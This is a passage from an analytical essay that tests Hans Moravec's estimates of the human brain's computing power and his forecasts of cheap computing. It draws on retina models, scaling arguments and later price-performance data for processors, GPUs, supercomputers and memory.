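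Carlsmith treats these results as only weak evidence for a higher estimate. Nobody has shown that the networks need to be as large as they are, and he is unsure how they would scale up to a whole retina. He also compares the Stanford model with EfficientNet-B2, a network that names the objects in pictures. EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10 billion FLOP/s to process ten color images a second, each 224 pixels square. That is half of what the Stanford model uses for a much smaller black-and-white patch, even though naming objects probably includes some of the retina's work, such as finding edges.

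The first layer of the Stanford model accounts for about 95% of the computation needed to predict one cell, and this could clearly be reduced. Some filters can be split into a part that handles space and a part that handles time. A program could then apply the spatial part to each new frame, which takes 225 multiplications, and combine the result with stored results from earlier frames, which takes another 40, for a total of 265 instead of 9,000. This would work only where such filters fit the retina's behavior well enough. The same kind of shortcut made Moravec's own mapping program a hundred times faster.

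The networks also have a harder task than the one Moravec set, because they predict the firing of particular cells, which partly reflects the limits of the optic nerve. Virgili and Marre describe the retina as compressing the output of about 100 million light-sensitive cells into a million fibers. A robot can avoid this compression if the cable from its camera has enough bandwidth.

The networks, however, do not yet reproduce everything the retina does. The Stanford group trained its model on salamander cells, and as of 2020 had barely tested it in dim light or checked whether it captured the way cells fire together. Azeglio and colleagues have since improved the accuracy of a later version by modifying its first layer to multiply neighboring pixels together. Its predictions then had a correlation of 0.75 with the salamander cells' responses, compared with 0.80 between the cells' own responses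 to repeated showings of the same scene. The extra multiplications increase the computation in the first layer, so this result is not evidence that an accurate model can run with little computation.

Experts disagree about how much work remains. Baccus thought in 2020 that full models of the retina's responses to natural scenes were close, and that scaled-up versions of his networks would probably be adequate. E. J. Chichilnisky, who develops artificial retinas at Stanford, says in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky* (2020) that researchers are "not that close" to reproducing the retina's code, and that nobody knows which of a model's errors a person would notice. Baccus illustrates why this matters with a model that misses a tiger in the bushes, an error that might barely lower its correlation with the retina.

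An estimate that Carlsmith attributes to the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar falls between Moravec's figure and those from the networks. It is based on at least one multiplication at each of the retina's roughly one billion synapses (connections between neurons) about 12 times a second. That comes to at least 10 billion FLOP/s, or 10,000 MIPS.

Moravec's estimate of 1,000 MIPS is therefore probably too low for everything the retina does, since it leaves out known functions and uses a slow frame rate. A range of 1,000 to 100,000 MIPS seems more plausible than the millions implied by the networks, whose designers aimed for accuracy rather than efficiency. The table counts one FLOP as one instruction. Its last column shows how many times computer power would have to double to get from Moravec's figure to each estimate.

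| Assumption | Retina, in MIPS | Extra doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's 1998 figures | 1,000 | 0 |
| 300 instructions per detection instead of 100 | 3,000 | 1.6 |
| A third of the cells cost ten times as much | 4,000 | 2 |
| 100 updates a second instead of 10 | 10,000 | 3.3 |
| All three of these changes together | 120,000 | 6.9 |
| One multiplication per synapse, 12 times a second | at least 10,000 | at least 3.3 |
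| Stanford network, scaled to a million cells | 9 million | 13 |
| Batty network, one copy per cell | 100 million | 17 |

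## Scaling from the retina to the whole brain

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's. This assumes that equal amounts of brain and retinal tissue do equal amounts of computing. The result depends on how one measures the amount of tissue, and Moravec changed his mind about that. His estimate rose from 10 trillion ops in *Mind Children* (1988) to 100 trillion ten years later.

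### Neurons or cubic centimeters

In 2004, Moravec wrote that he had reached the first figure, 10 trillion ops, by neuron count. But the retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain about 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000, which gives only 1 trillion ops. To reach 10 trillion he needed a ratio of 10,000. He noted in the book that retinal neurons are smaller and more tightly packed than average, so 10,000 was apparently a compromise between the ratio of neurons and the much larger ratio of volumes.

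In the 1998 paper, Moravec switched to using volume alone, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Taking the brain's volume as 1,500 cubic centimeters, he got a brain-to-retina ratio of 100,000 and an estimate of 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second. This estimate implies that the average neuron in the brain does about a hundred times as much work as one in the retina, at 1,000 instructions per second compared with 10.

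Scaling by neuron count and scaling by volume give very different estimates for the cerebellum, a tightly folded structure at the back of the brain. It holds about four-fifths of the brain's neurons in about a tenth of its mass, so it would do most of the brain's computing by the first method and about a tenth by the second. People who lack a cerebellum usually have trouble with movement and speech but keep much of their ability to think. That fits scaling by volume better, though it is only one comparison.

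### The size of the retina

Moravec's brain-to-retina size ratio of 100,000 does not match the dimensions in his 1998 paper, which describes the retina as less than a centimeter square and half a millimeter thick. A full square centimeter at that thickness has a volume of 0.05 cubic centimeters, and the brain is 30,000 times as large. A ratio of 100,000 would require a retinal area of under a third of a square centimeter.

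Moravec gives different dimensions in *Robots, After All*, where he describes the retina as a patch a tenth of a millimeter thick and two centimeters across. If the patch is round, the brain-to-retina volume ratio is about 48,000. He gives a conversion rate of 50,000 MIPS per gram of tissue, which implies a retina of 0.02 grams and a brain 75,000 times as heavy. He rounds the resulting 75 million MIPS up to "almost 100 million" and calls the whole step "a risky extrapolation".

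Kolb, in *Facts and Figures concerning the human retina*, gives the retina's area as 1,094 square millimeters, more than three times that of Moravec's two-centimeter patch. The retina's thickness ranges from 0.08 millimeters at the outer edge to 0.32 at the rim of the fovea. Sarpeshkar uses an average of 0.16 millimeters.

| Dimensions used | Area (mm²) | Thickness (mm) | Volume (mm³) | Brain ÷ retina |
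|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | under 100 | 0.5 | under 50 | over 30,000 |
| Moravec, 2003 | 314 | 0.1 | 31 | 48,000 |
| Published area, thinnest point | 1,094 | 0.08 | 88 | 17,000 |
| Published area, average thickness | 1,094 | 0.16 | 175 | 8,600 |
| Published area, thickest point | 1,094 | 0.32 | 350 | 4,300 |

Some published figures would lower the ratio further. Kolb, in *Simple Anatomy of the Retina*, gives a round figure of half a millimeter for the retina's thickness, which makes the brain only about 2,700 times as large. Sarpeshkar puts the retina's weight at 0.4 grams, for a ratio of 3,750, but he assumes an area of 2,500 square millimeters. That is too big for one eye, since a sphere 22 millimeters across, the diameter Kolb uses for her area, has a surface of only about 1,520 square millimeters.

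The best single value for the scaling factor is probably somewhat under 10,000. At 8,600, Moravec's method gives 8.6 million MIPS, or about 9 trillion ops. Measuring the volume properly therefore reverses the change he made in 1998 and gives almost exactly his 1988 estimate. The match is partly luck, because the figure of 1,000 MIPS for the retina is probably too low.

### Sandberg's objections

In 1998, Moravec had to defend his use of volume to scale from the retina to the whole brain. Anders Sandberg, writing in the same peer commentary as Hanson, argued that tissues with such different structures can't be compared by volume. The retina has to be a thin sheet to work, while the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute much more. The retina is also highly optimized and rather uniform, so it may be a poor sample of the brain.

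Sandberg preferred to scale by the number of neurons. He put the brain at 100 billion to a trillion neurons, 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, and concluded that Moravec's 100 million MIPS might be 10 to 100 times too small. But multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by 1,000 to 10,000 gives 1 to 10 million MIPS, so by this ratio Moravec's figure is 10 to 100 times too large. Moravec did not mention the error in his reply.

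Sandberg also made a separate estimate that did come out higher. He divided the cortex's 30 billion cells into columns of about 100 cells each, treated each column as a single unit, and rounded the number of columns to 100 million. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are

100 million × 1 million = 100 trillion links.

If each link carries 100 signals per second and each signal takes one instruction, the cortex needs 10¹⁶ instructions per second, or 10 billion MIPS, which is 100 times Moravec's figure.

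The inputs are very rough. The estimate uses 100 million columns, but thirty billion cells would make 300 million. Because the number of links grows with the square of the number of columns, the larger figure would have raised the answer ninefold. The estimate also assumes a rate of 100 signals per second, far above the average of about 5 that Sarpeshkar uses. The lower rate would instead cut the answer by a factor of 20.

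Moravec defended scaling by brain volume rather than neuron count. He argued that two small neurons use about as much material and energy as one neuron twice the size, and that evolution can produce either. He therefore expected evolution to maximize computation per cubic centimeter, regardless of the number of cells. He suggested that one neuron with 10,000 synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each.

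That example supports counting synapses. If the retina has about a billion of them, as Sarpeshkar estimates, and the brain has 100 trillion to a quadrillion, the ratio is 100,000 to a million, and the brain needs 100 trillion to a quadrillion ops. Moravec could have kept his 1998 figure by counting synapses instead of relying on the retina's volume.

Moravec conceded that scaling up from the retina could make his estimate of the brain's computing power too high or too low. Because vision is so important and the retina must be so thin and transparent, it may have evolved to fit in more computation than ordinary brain tissue does, which would make the estimate too high. But the rest of the brain doesn't have to be transparent and may have evolved better designs, in which case the estimate would be too low.

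The brain also constantly changes its connections with experience, which the retina probably does much less. Moravec's figure of 1,000 MIPS accounts for detecting edges and motion, but not for learning to detect anything new. In *Mind Children* and afterward, he scaled up that figure as if it accounted for everything the brain does.

### Counting switches in 1976

Moravec rejected Sandberg's count of signals on principle, although he had counted switching himself twenty-two years earlier. He wrote that the same final computation can take very different amounts of switching, and that what matters is the computation, "not the fuss in doing it".

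In the 1976 memo, Moravec measured computing power by how unpredictably a system changes state. A system that can move to any of N equally likely states in t seconds has a power of log₂(N)/t bits per second. He assumed that the human nervous system has 40 billion neurons and that each is either firing or not, and can change once per millisecond. That gives

40 billion bits ÷ 0.001 seconds = 40 trillion bits per second.

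For the PDP-10, Moravec counted the possible instructions. Each microsecond, the machine could carry out one of 32 instructions on one of 16 registers and one of 262,144 memory locations. That makes 2²⁷ combinations, or 27 bits per microsecond, for a maximum of 27 million bits per second. He estimated that the brain was about a million times as powerful. A million machines at 1 MIPS each would perform a trillion operations per second, the figure Moravec later gave for his first estimate of the brain.

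The calculation's figure for the brain is too high. A neuron supplies a full bit per millisecond only if it has an even chance of firing in each millisecond. At five spikes per second, it fires in one millisecond out of 200, and Moravec's formula then gives it about 45 bits per second instead of 1,000. The total falls to about 1.8 trillion bits per second.

Moravec himself pointed out a worse problem, which is that he counted the brain's individual components but the computer's whole instructions. Measured by its components, a processor built from 100,000 devices, each able to switch in a ten-millionth of a second, has a potential power of a trillion bits per second, only 40 times less than the brain's. Most of the millionfold gap therefore came from the way a general-purpose computer uses its parts, and wiring the same parts for one particular job could close much of that gap. The later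 estimates based on the retina avoid this problem because they compare two ways of doing the same job.

### Memory and chess as checks

The 1998 paper offers two reasons to trust the figure of 100 million MIPS. One concerns memory. Researchers believe that the brain stores most of what it learns in its synapses, as molecular changes that make each connection stronger or weaker. Moravec assumed that each synapse can be in enough different states to hold one byte:

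100 trillion synapses × 1 byte = 100 million megabytes.

By Moravec's estimate, the brain would have one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of computing power. He had noticed the same ratio in computers from the 1940s onward. A machine with this ratio can run through its whole memory in about a second, a pace that suits work with people. The first Macintosh, with 1/8 megabyte and 1/2 MIPS, seemed fast but could hold only small programs. The last model with that processor speed had 4 megabytes and was intolerably slow.

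Sandberg agreed that one byte per synapse fit the experience of people who model neurons. But the match between memory and speed only weakly supports the speed estimate. A brain need not run through its memory in exactly one second, and Moravec named useful machines with ratios above and below this one. With his 1988 figure, the time would be ten seconds, which is still reasonable for a person.

The ratio of memory to speed has also stopped holding for AI hardware. By Moravec's speed estimate, a single V100 chip, at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, is fast enough to match a human brain. But the chip has at most 32 gigabytes of memory, so matching the brain by his memory estimate would take about 3,000 chips. A forecast based only on speed can therefore predict human-equivalent hardware too early.

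His other check was against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special-purpose chips processed chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, about one-thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Since the two players were nearly equal, he reasoned, Kasparov's brain must have been about one-thirtieth efficient at chess. He found that plausible and counted the match as support for his estimate.

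Moravec calculated Kasparov's efficiency by dividing Deep Blue's power by the brain estimate he was checking. He had no independent measurement of that efficiency, so almost any estimate would have passed. If the brain runs at 10 million MIPS, Kasparov's efficiency was about a third, and if it runs at 10 billion, about one in 3,000. Either figure could sound plausible, because brains did not evolve to play chess. Moravec rated people at under a millionth of a MIPS for ordinary arithmetic, which makes their efficiency at it less than one part in 100 trillion.

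Deep Blue's speed was also a poor measure of what chess requires. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, a program running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with a grandmaster-level performance. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions per second, compared with about 200 million for Deep Blue. Using that program instead of Deep Blue as the benchmark would lower the estimate of Kasparov's efficiency by a factor of thousands, even though his brain would be the same.

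### Other estimates of the brain

Most other estimates multiply the number of synapses by how often a signal crosses each one and by the operations needed to handle a signal. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, used a quadrillion synapses and ten signals per second, giving 10¹⁶ operations per second. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used half as many synapses but 100 signals per second and five bits per signal, giving 2.5 × 10¹⁷. He rounded this to 10¹⁷ and treated it as an upper limit, with Moravec's 10¹⁴ as the low alternative.

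Bostrom thought the low figure might well be right. His upper limit assumes that every signal matters, but neurons often fire together in large groups so that their signal can be detected above the noise. An efficient program could skip this repetition. Moravec's method already leaves out any repetition in the retina, and Bostrom saw no reason to expect less repetition in the cortex.

Merkle also estimated the brain's computing power from its energy use. A nerve impulse uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules to travel a millimeter along an insulated fiber. If the brain uses 10 watts to send impulses, they can travel a combined 2 × 10¹⁵ millimeters per second at most, and he guessed that they cross about one synapse per millimeter. He repeated Moravec's calculation with 100 detections per second instead of ten, and with a brain 100 to 10,000 times the size of the retina, and got 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations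 per second. His overall range was 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations per second.

Carlsmith compared dozens of such estimates in Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*. His preferred range, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, is also based on synapses. It allows one FLOP for each signal, or up to a hundred times more to cover learning and whatever else neurons do. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%. The estimates based on synapses agree partly because they share a method, as Carlsmith warned, so an error in that method would affect them all.

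Estimates that apply Moravec's approach to other abilities are a better test of his result. Carlsmith lists two by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. One starts from a program that locates sounds, which needs about 10¹¹ calculations per second to match brain regions containing at least 0.1% of the neurons. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives about 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The other starts from a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum and gives 10¹⁵. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, based his estimate on neural networks that recognize images, transcribe speech and translate text. He concluded in 2019 that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s probably equals or exceeds the brain's capacity. These results are within a factor of ten of Moravec's 1998 figure, although each requires a guess about how much of the brain performs the task.

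Language models now allow a similar comparison for reasoning. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights to produce each token (a word or piece of a word), which takes about 74 billion operations. At 50 tokens per second, it needs roughly 4 trillion operations per second, or 4% of Moravec's 1998 figure for the whole brain. R1 solved about four-fifths of the problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, and at that speed it can finish within the 12 minutes per problem that contestants get. This is not an estimate for a whole brain, because R1 cannot see or control a body and does not go on learning as a person does. But it makes it hard to argue that mathematical reasoning needs thousands of times more computing than Moravec allowed for the whole brain.

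Much higher estimates are usually for something more demanding than Moravec's forecast, which needs only a machine that performs as well as a person. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain, that is, to copy its workings closely enough that the copy behaves like the original. According to Open Philanthropy, their figures run from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for one that follows single molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop on the subject, most participants expected the necessary detail to lie between individual spiking neurons (10¹⁸ FLOP/s) and the cell's chemistry (10²⁵ FLOP/s).

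The last column of the table shows how far each estimate would move the date of human-equivalent hardware from the date based on 10¹⁴ ops. These shifts are based on the assumption that price-performance doubles every 18 months, so each factor of ten moves the date by five years. One FLOP or one synapse operation counts as one op.

| Estimate | Method | Ops | Change in date, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
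| Moravec, 1988 | Retina, scaled by 10,000 | 10¹³ | −5 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ | 0 |
| Sandberg, 1998 | Retina, scaled by neurons (corrected) | 10¹² to 10¹³ | −10 to −5 |
| Sandberg, 1998 | Links between cortical columns | 10¹⁶ | +10 |
| Merkle, 1989 | Retina, synapses and energy | 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ | −5 to +10 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Retina (low), synapses (high) | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ | 0 to +15 |
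| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Emulation, range favored in the poll | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ | +20 to +55 |
| Drexler, 2019 | Neural networks for several tasks | 10¹⁵ or less | +5 or less |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Mainly synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | −5 to +15 |

Changing the estimate of the brain's computing power by a factor of 1,000 moves the forecast date by 10, 15 or 20 years, depending on whether price-performance doubles every 12, 18 or 24 months. Bostrom, for example, expected the best supercomputers to reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008, and his own upper limit, a thousand times higher, between 2015 and 2024.

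## Projecting the price of computing and checking the curve

After estimating the brain's computing power, Moravec needed to know when that much computing would become cheap. He made price projections in 1976, 1988 and 1998, and assumed a different rate of progress each time.

### The projections of 1976 and 1988

In the 1976 memo, Moravec started from the price of transistors. A transistor cost $100 in 1951, $1 in 1960 and 8 cents in 1965. By 1976, the transistors in a $5 pocket calculator cost a twentieth of a cent each. Counting gains in speed and reliability, he estimated that the price fell steadily by a factor of ten every five years, or by half every 18 months.

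At that rate, prices would fall a hundredfold in a decade. Moravec forecast a thousandfold fall instead, because he had noticed that prices fell much faster when electronics reached a new mass market, as had happened with transistor radios and was happening with calculators. He expected microprocessors to cause a hundredfold fall within five years, followed by the usual tenfold fall in the next five. In 1976, a large buyer could get a small LSI-11 computer with extra memory, somewhat less powerful than the PDP-10, for $1,000. Moravec thought a million of these would match a brain. A million dollars bought a thousand of them, but would buy the equivalent of a million after a thousandfold fall in price.

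From 1975 to 1985, the price of computing fell much less than the thousandfold Moravec had predicted. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) traced the cost of computing back to pencil and paper. He found that it fell by 21.6% a year over that decade, after inflation. This is a logarithmic rate, so over ten years the cost fell by a factor of e^2.16, or about nine. In the following decade, it fell about 1,700-fold. Moravec was right that computing could become a thousand times cheaper in ten years, but the drop started about ten years later than he predicted.

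For *Mind Children*, Moravec assumed a thousandfold gain every 20 years, or a doubling every two years. But the book's forecasts of a $10 million supercomputer in 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer in 2030 require the price to fall ten-thousandfold, ten times more than his rate allows. In 2004, Moravec recalled the later machine's price as $10,000, which fits the rate exactly. The $1,000 figure could also be consistent, because personal computers provide more speed per dollar than supercomputers. Nordhaus calculated that an IBM supercomputer at its 2002 list price cost about 34 times as much per unit of speed as a Dell personal computer in 2004.

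### The 1998 curve

For *Robot*, Moravec plotted the power and cost of 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (Moravec, 1998) credits a New York University computer architecture class with the data for 1987 to 1994.

The early machines were mechanical calculators, which have no instructions to count. Nordhaus describes how Moravec put them on the same scale as computers. Moravec defined computing power as the amount of information a machine delivers per second, using a standard word of 32 bits, long enough for a nine-digit number. He assumed seven additions for every multiplication, so the average time per operation is

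(7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8.

Someone who needs 7 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them takes a weighted average of about 16 seconds per operation. A computer that adds in 1 microsecond and multiplies in 9 has a weighted average of 2 microseconds, which makes it about eight million times as fast.

This method ignores software and most of what modern computers do besides arithmetic, but the numbers it requires are available for almost every computer since 1940. It also works well over a huge range of speeds. To check his own index of computer power, which combines several kinds of speed test, Nordhaus applied Moravec's formula to the times a Dell computer took for a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The formula rated the Dell as 470 billion times as fast as a person, and the index gave 410 billion.

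By Moravec's measure, the computing power that a fixed sum could buy grew a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, and by the late 1990s it was doubling every year. His curve bent upward on a logarithmic chart, where a constant doubling time would produce a straight line, and he thought this hinted at even shorter doubling times to come.

Nordhaus's data show a less regular pattern. By his figures, the doubling time was about 18 months from 1945 to 1955, lengthened to more than three years between 1975 and 1985, and then shortened to 11 months. He could not explain the slowdown. If progress had already slowed and recovered once, the recent acceleration was weak evidence that progress would keep accelerating.

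Moravec's forecast of the 2020s left some room for a slowdown. According to Moravec, personal computers passed 100 MIPS in 1997. Reaching 100 million MIPS would take another 20 doublings, which would last until 2017 at one doubling per year and until 2027 at one every 18 months.

### Why he expected progress to continue

In his 1998 paper, Moravec answered the many engineers who expected the curve to flatten by describing an earlier scare. In the mid-1970s, the smallest details on a chip were about 3 micrometers across, barely larger than the wavelength of the light used to print them. Engineers warned that smaller circuits would leak, overheat and suffer from random variations in the material. But manufacturers switched to light of shorter wavelengths, lowered voltages and improved insulation, and progress sped up. Many of the solutions had already existed in research laboratories before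 the industry needed them. Moravec concluded that such problems can be solved when there is enough financial incentive.

By 1996 the warnings had returned, because circuit details were approaching 0.1 micrometers, where electrons would start to leak through barriers by quantum tunneling, and a new factory cost nearly a billion dollars. Moravec saw the expensive factories as a sign of a healthy market in which giant companies competed to cut costs. He also expected new devices to replace the ordinary transistor, mainly single-electron transistors and quantum dots, which use the wave behavior of electrons and work better as they get smaller. At about 0.01 micrometers, they would work at room temperature and could be packed more than a thousand times as densely as the circuits of 1998. He also mentioned single-molecule switches and quantum computers.

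None of these devices has replaced the silicon transistor in ordinary computers, and neither have the main candidates in the 1976 memo, which included magnetic bubbles for storage and superconducting switches. Instead, the industry kept shrinking and redesigning the transistor, and eventually printed it with extreme ultraviolet light. Moravec was therefore more accurate about the effect of financial incentives than about which devices would succeed.

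Heat ended the rapid gains in processor speed. Engineers had listed it as a problem in both the 1970s and 1996.

### Prices since 1998

Moravec was right about how fast computers were improving when he wrote. Nordhaus's figures give a doubling time of about 14 months from 1995 to 2006. This check is only partly independent, because the two men shared some data. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) warns that several well-known price histories, including an earlier version of Nordhaus's, reuse Moravec's numbers. It also describes a 2008 analysis by Sandberg and Bostrom that apparently did not draw on those numbers directly. They found that MIPS per dollar had most recently been growing tenfold every 3.5 years, or doubling in just over a year.

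The yearly doubling ended in the early 2000s, at least for processors, the chips that run a computer's ordinary programs. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) combined processor prices with scores on standard speed tests. Averaged over four kinds of test, their figures give a doubling time of about 18 months from 2000 to 2005, 3.4 years from 2005 to 2015, and 21 years from 2015 to 2022. Over the whole period the cost of computing fell by a factor of roughly 100, whereas yearly doubling would have cut it by a factor of four million.

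Until about 2004, a transistor's power consumption shrank in proportion to its area. Manufacturers could therefore fit more transistors on a chip, and run them faster, without making the chip hotter. This relationship, called Dennard scaling, then broke down. Transistors kept shrinking, but running them much faster would have produced too much heat. In late 2005, the processor in an $809 Dell desktop ran at 3 billion cycles per second. Twenty years later, a good desktop processor runs at about 5 billion.

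Manufacturers responded by putting several processors, called cores, on each chip. Sixteen cores can do sixteen separate jobs at once but cannot necessarily finish one job sooner, so Coyle and Hampton's results depend heavily on the test. For many whole-number tasks run side by side, the doubling time from 2015 to 2022 was about six years, while for single tasks using decimal arithmetic the cost of computing rose. They suggest that demand for AI and other heavy computing may have pushed up prices, and that the pandemic and chip shortages may have pushed them up further.

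Graphics chips (GPUs) kept improving faster. They contain thousands of simple arithmetic units that apply the same step to many numbers at once, which suits neural networks as well as video games. *Trends in GPU price-performance*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, covers 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and finds that their FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. For the GPUs that AI researchers commonly used, it doubled every 2.07 years, though the difference was not statistically significant.

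Progress has since sped up again. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), AI chip performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023. Part of the gain comes from specialized circuits. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these, the tensor core, which Nvidia introduced in 2017 to multiply small grids of numbers. The first version performed 64 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle, compared with one for an ordinary core on the same chip.

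| Hardware | Period | Doubling time of price-performance |
|---|---|---|
| Computers (Nordhaus) | 1975–1985 | 3.2 years |
| Computers (Nordhaus) | 1985–1995 | 11 months |
| Computers (Nordhaus) | 1995–2006 | 14 months |
| Processors (Coyle and Hampton) | 2000–2005 | 1.5 years |
| Processors (Coyle and Hampton) | 2005–2015 | 3.4 years |
| Processors (Coyle and Hampton) | 2015–2022 | 21 years |
| Graphics chips, 32-bit (Epoch AI) | 2006–2021 | 2.5 years |
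| AI chips (Epoch AI) | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years |

Growth in supercomputer speed slowed later. The TOP500 ranks the fastest supercomputers twice a year, regardless of price. Nordhaus reports that the speed of its leading machine rose from 59.7 billion FLOP/s in June 1993 to 280.6 trillion in November 2006, doubling every 13 months. This fulfilled a prediction in Moravec's 1998 paper that within a decade the largest supercomputers would have more than enough power to match a brain. The leading machine passed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 2005 and 10¹⁷ in 2018, both within Bostrom's windows.

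The yearly doubling lasted until about 2011, when Japan's K computer reached 10.5 quadrillion FLOP/s. El Capitan, in California, reached 1.74 quintillion in November 2024, a doubling every 21 months from the K computer's speed. Speed per dollar has grown less than speed since 1998, because the largest machines cost tens of millions of dollars then and hundreds of millions now.

### The claims for 10 trillion operations per second

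Moravec's first hardware claim in *Mind Children*, 10 trillion ops for $10 million before 2010, came true more than six years early. Virginia Tech linked 1,100 dual-processor Macintosh G5 computers into a cluster that cost about $6 million by Moravec's account. It ranked third in the TOP500 list of November 2003, at 10.28 trillion FLOP/s. The claim passes a demanding test, since this speed was measured on a real calculation in 64-bit arithmetic. The cluster also cost about 60% of what Moravec had allowed, which leaves room for error in any reasonable conversion between FLOPs and instructions.

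Moravec's second claim was that $1,000 would buy 10 trillion operations per second by 2030. Sony's PlayStation 5, released in November 2020 for $499, has a peak speed of 10.28 trillion FLOP/s, coincidentally the same figure as the Virginia Tech cluster's. That price includes memory and storage. On this measure, Moravec's claim came true about ten years early.

The two speeds are not equivalent, however. The console's figure is a theoretical maximum for its graphics chip in 32-bit arithmetic, and in 64-bit arithmetic it is far slower. The claim also looks much worse for ordinary processors. AMD's Ryzen 9 9950X, a desktop processor released in 2024 for $649, has 16 cores. If each completes about four instructions per cycle at 5 billion cycles per second, the chip runs at

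16 × 4 × 5 billion = 320 billion instructions per second, or 320,000 MIPS.

That is about a thirtieth of 10 million MIPS.

### The claim for 100 million MIPS

In his 1998 paper, Moravec predicts that $1,000 will buy 100 million MIPS, along with 100 million megabytes of memory, before 2030. As of late 2026, whether the prediction has come true depends on which kind of computing one counts.

At 320,000 MIPS, the Ryzen, a general-purpose processor, falls short by a factor of about 300, or 8.3 doublings. Even at the six-year doubling time that Coyle and Hampton's figures imply for many whole-number tasks, closing the gap would take about half a century. In 1999, Moravec's $1,600 Apple laptop gave about 300 MIPS per $1,000, so general-purpose processors have taken 25 years to achieve the roughly thousandfold improvement he expected every ten years.

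Counting instructions may be too strict, though. The Ryzen has instructions that apply one step to 16 numbers at once, and if each number counts separately, its peak is about 5 trillion FLOP/s, or a twentieth of the target. Moravec based his scale on how fast a machine adds and multiplies, which is a reason to count each number separately. But he also distinguished between general and specialized speed, rating Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess and only 1,000 for everything else.

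Nvidia's RTX 5080 graphics card, released in January 2025 at a list price of $999, has a peak speed of about 56 trillion FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, a little over half the target of 100 trillion. If FLOP/s per dollar keeps doubling every two and a half years, a $1,000 card will pass the target around 2027, well before Moravec's deadline.

In some ways, this measure makes the forecast look better than it should. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes that such figures use theoretical peak speeds and leave out electricity and cooling. A graphics card also needs a computer around it, and the processor accounted for only $218 of the $809 Dell in Nordhaus's example. However, $1,000 in 1998 was worth about $2,000 in 2026 money, which allows one extra doubling of computing power if Moravec meant 1998 dollars.

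Neural networks usually work well with low-precision numbers, which take less circuitry to multiply. The RTX 5080's tensor cores reach about 113 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, even when they keep their running totals in 32 bits. By this measure, a $1,000 card met Moravec's target no later than January 2025.

Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* allows a broader comparison, covering the chips in large data centers. It multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. At the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 trillion of these bit-operations per second. For $1,000, that comes to

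- 175 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers,
- 87 trillion with 16-bit numbers, or
- the equivalent of 44 trillion with 32-bit numbers.

The last figure is probably closest to what Moravec meant, since he used 32-bit words as his standard. If it doubles every 1.7 years, it will reach 100 trillion at the end of 2027. However, nobody can buy $1,000 worth of such a chip. Nvidia's H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025, not including the server.

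Using shorter numbers also cannot speed up computing forever. Nvidia's chips have gone from 32 bits to 16, 8 and now 4, and Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that further gains of this kind are unlikely.

Moravec's figure of 100 million megabytes of memory equals 100,000 gigabytes, so a $1,000 budget allows one cent per gigabyte even if all of it goes to memory. In mid-2025, ordinary working memory cost roughly $3 per gigabyte, or $300,000 for the full amount. AI data centers have since bought so much of the supply that memory has become several times more expensive. At $10 per gigabyte, the full amount would cost $1 million, a thousand times the budget for the entire computer.

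Hard disks come much closer, at around $1,500 for 100,000 gigabytes before the shortage. But Moravec wanted a computer that could go through its whole memory in about a second, and four large disks holding that much data would need more than a day to read it all.

Moravec expected memory and speed to grow together because customers would spend their next dollar on whichever was limiting the computer. But Del Sozzo and colleagues found that in Nvidia's data center chips, 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size took more than three years to double. At those rates, speed grows about 130-fold in ten years and memory about eightfold.

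| Claim | Measure | Machine, year and price | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion ops for $10 million before 2010 | Measured 64-bit FLOP/s | Virginia Tech cluster, 2003, about $6 million | Met |
| 10 trillion ops for $1,000 by 2030 | Peak 32-bit FLOP/s | PlayStation 5, 2020, $499 | Met |
| 10 trillion ops for $1,000 by 2030 | Processor instructions | Ryzen 9 9950X, 2024, $649 | Short by a factor of 30 |
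| 100 million MIPS for $1,000 before 2030 | Processor instructions | Ryzen 9 9950X, 2024, $649 | Short by a factor of 300 |
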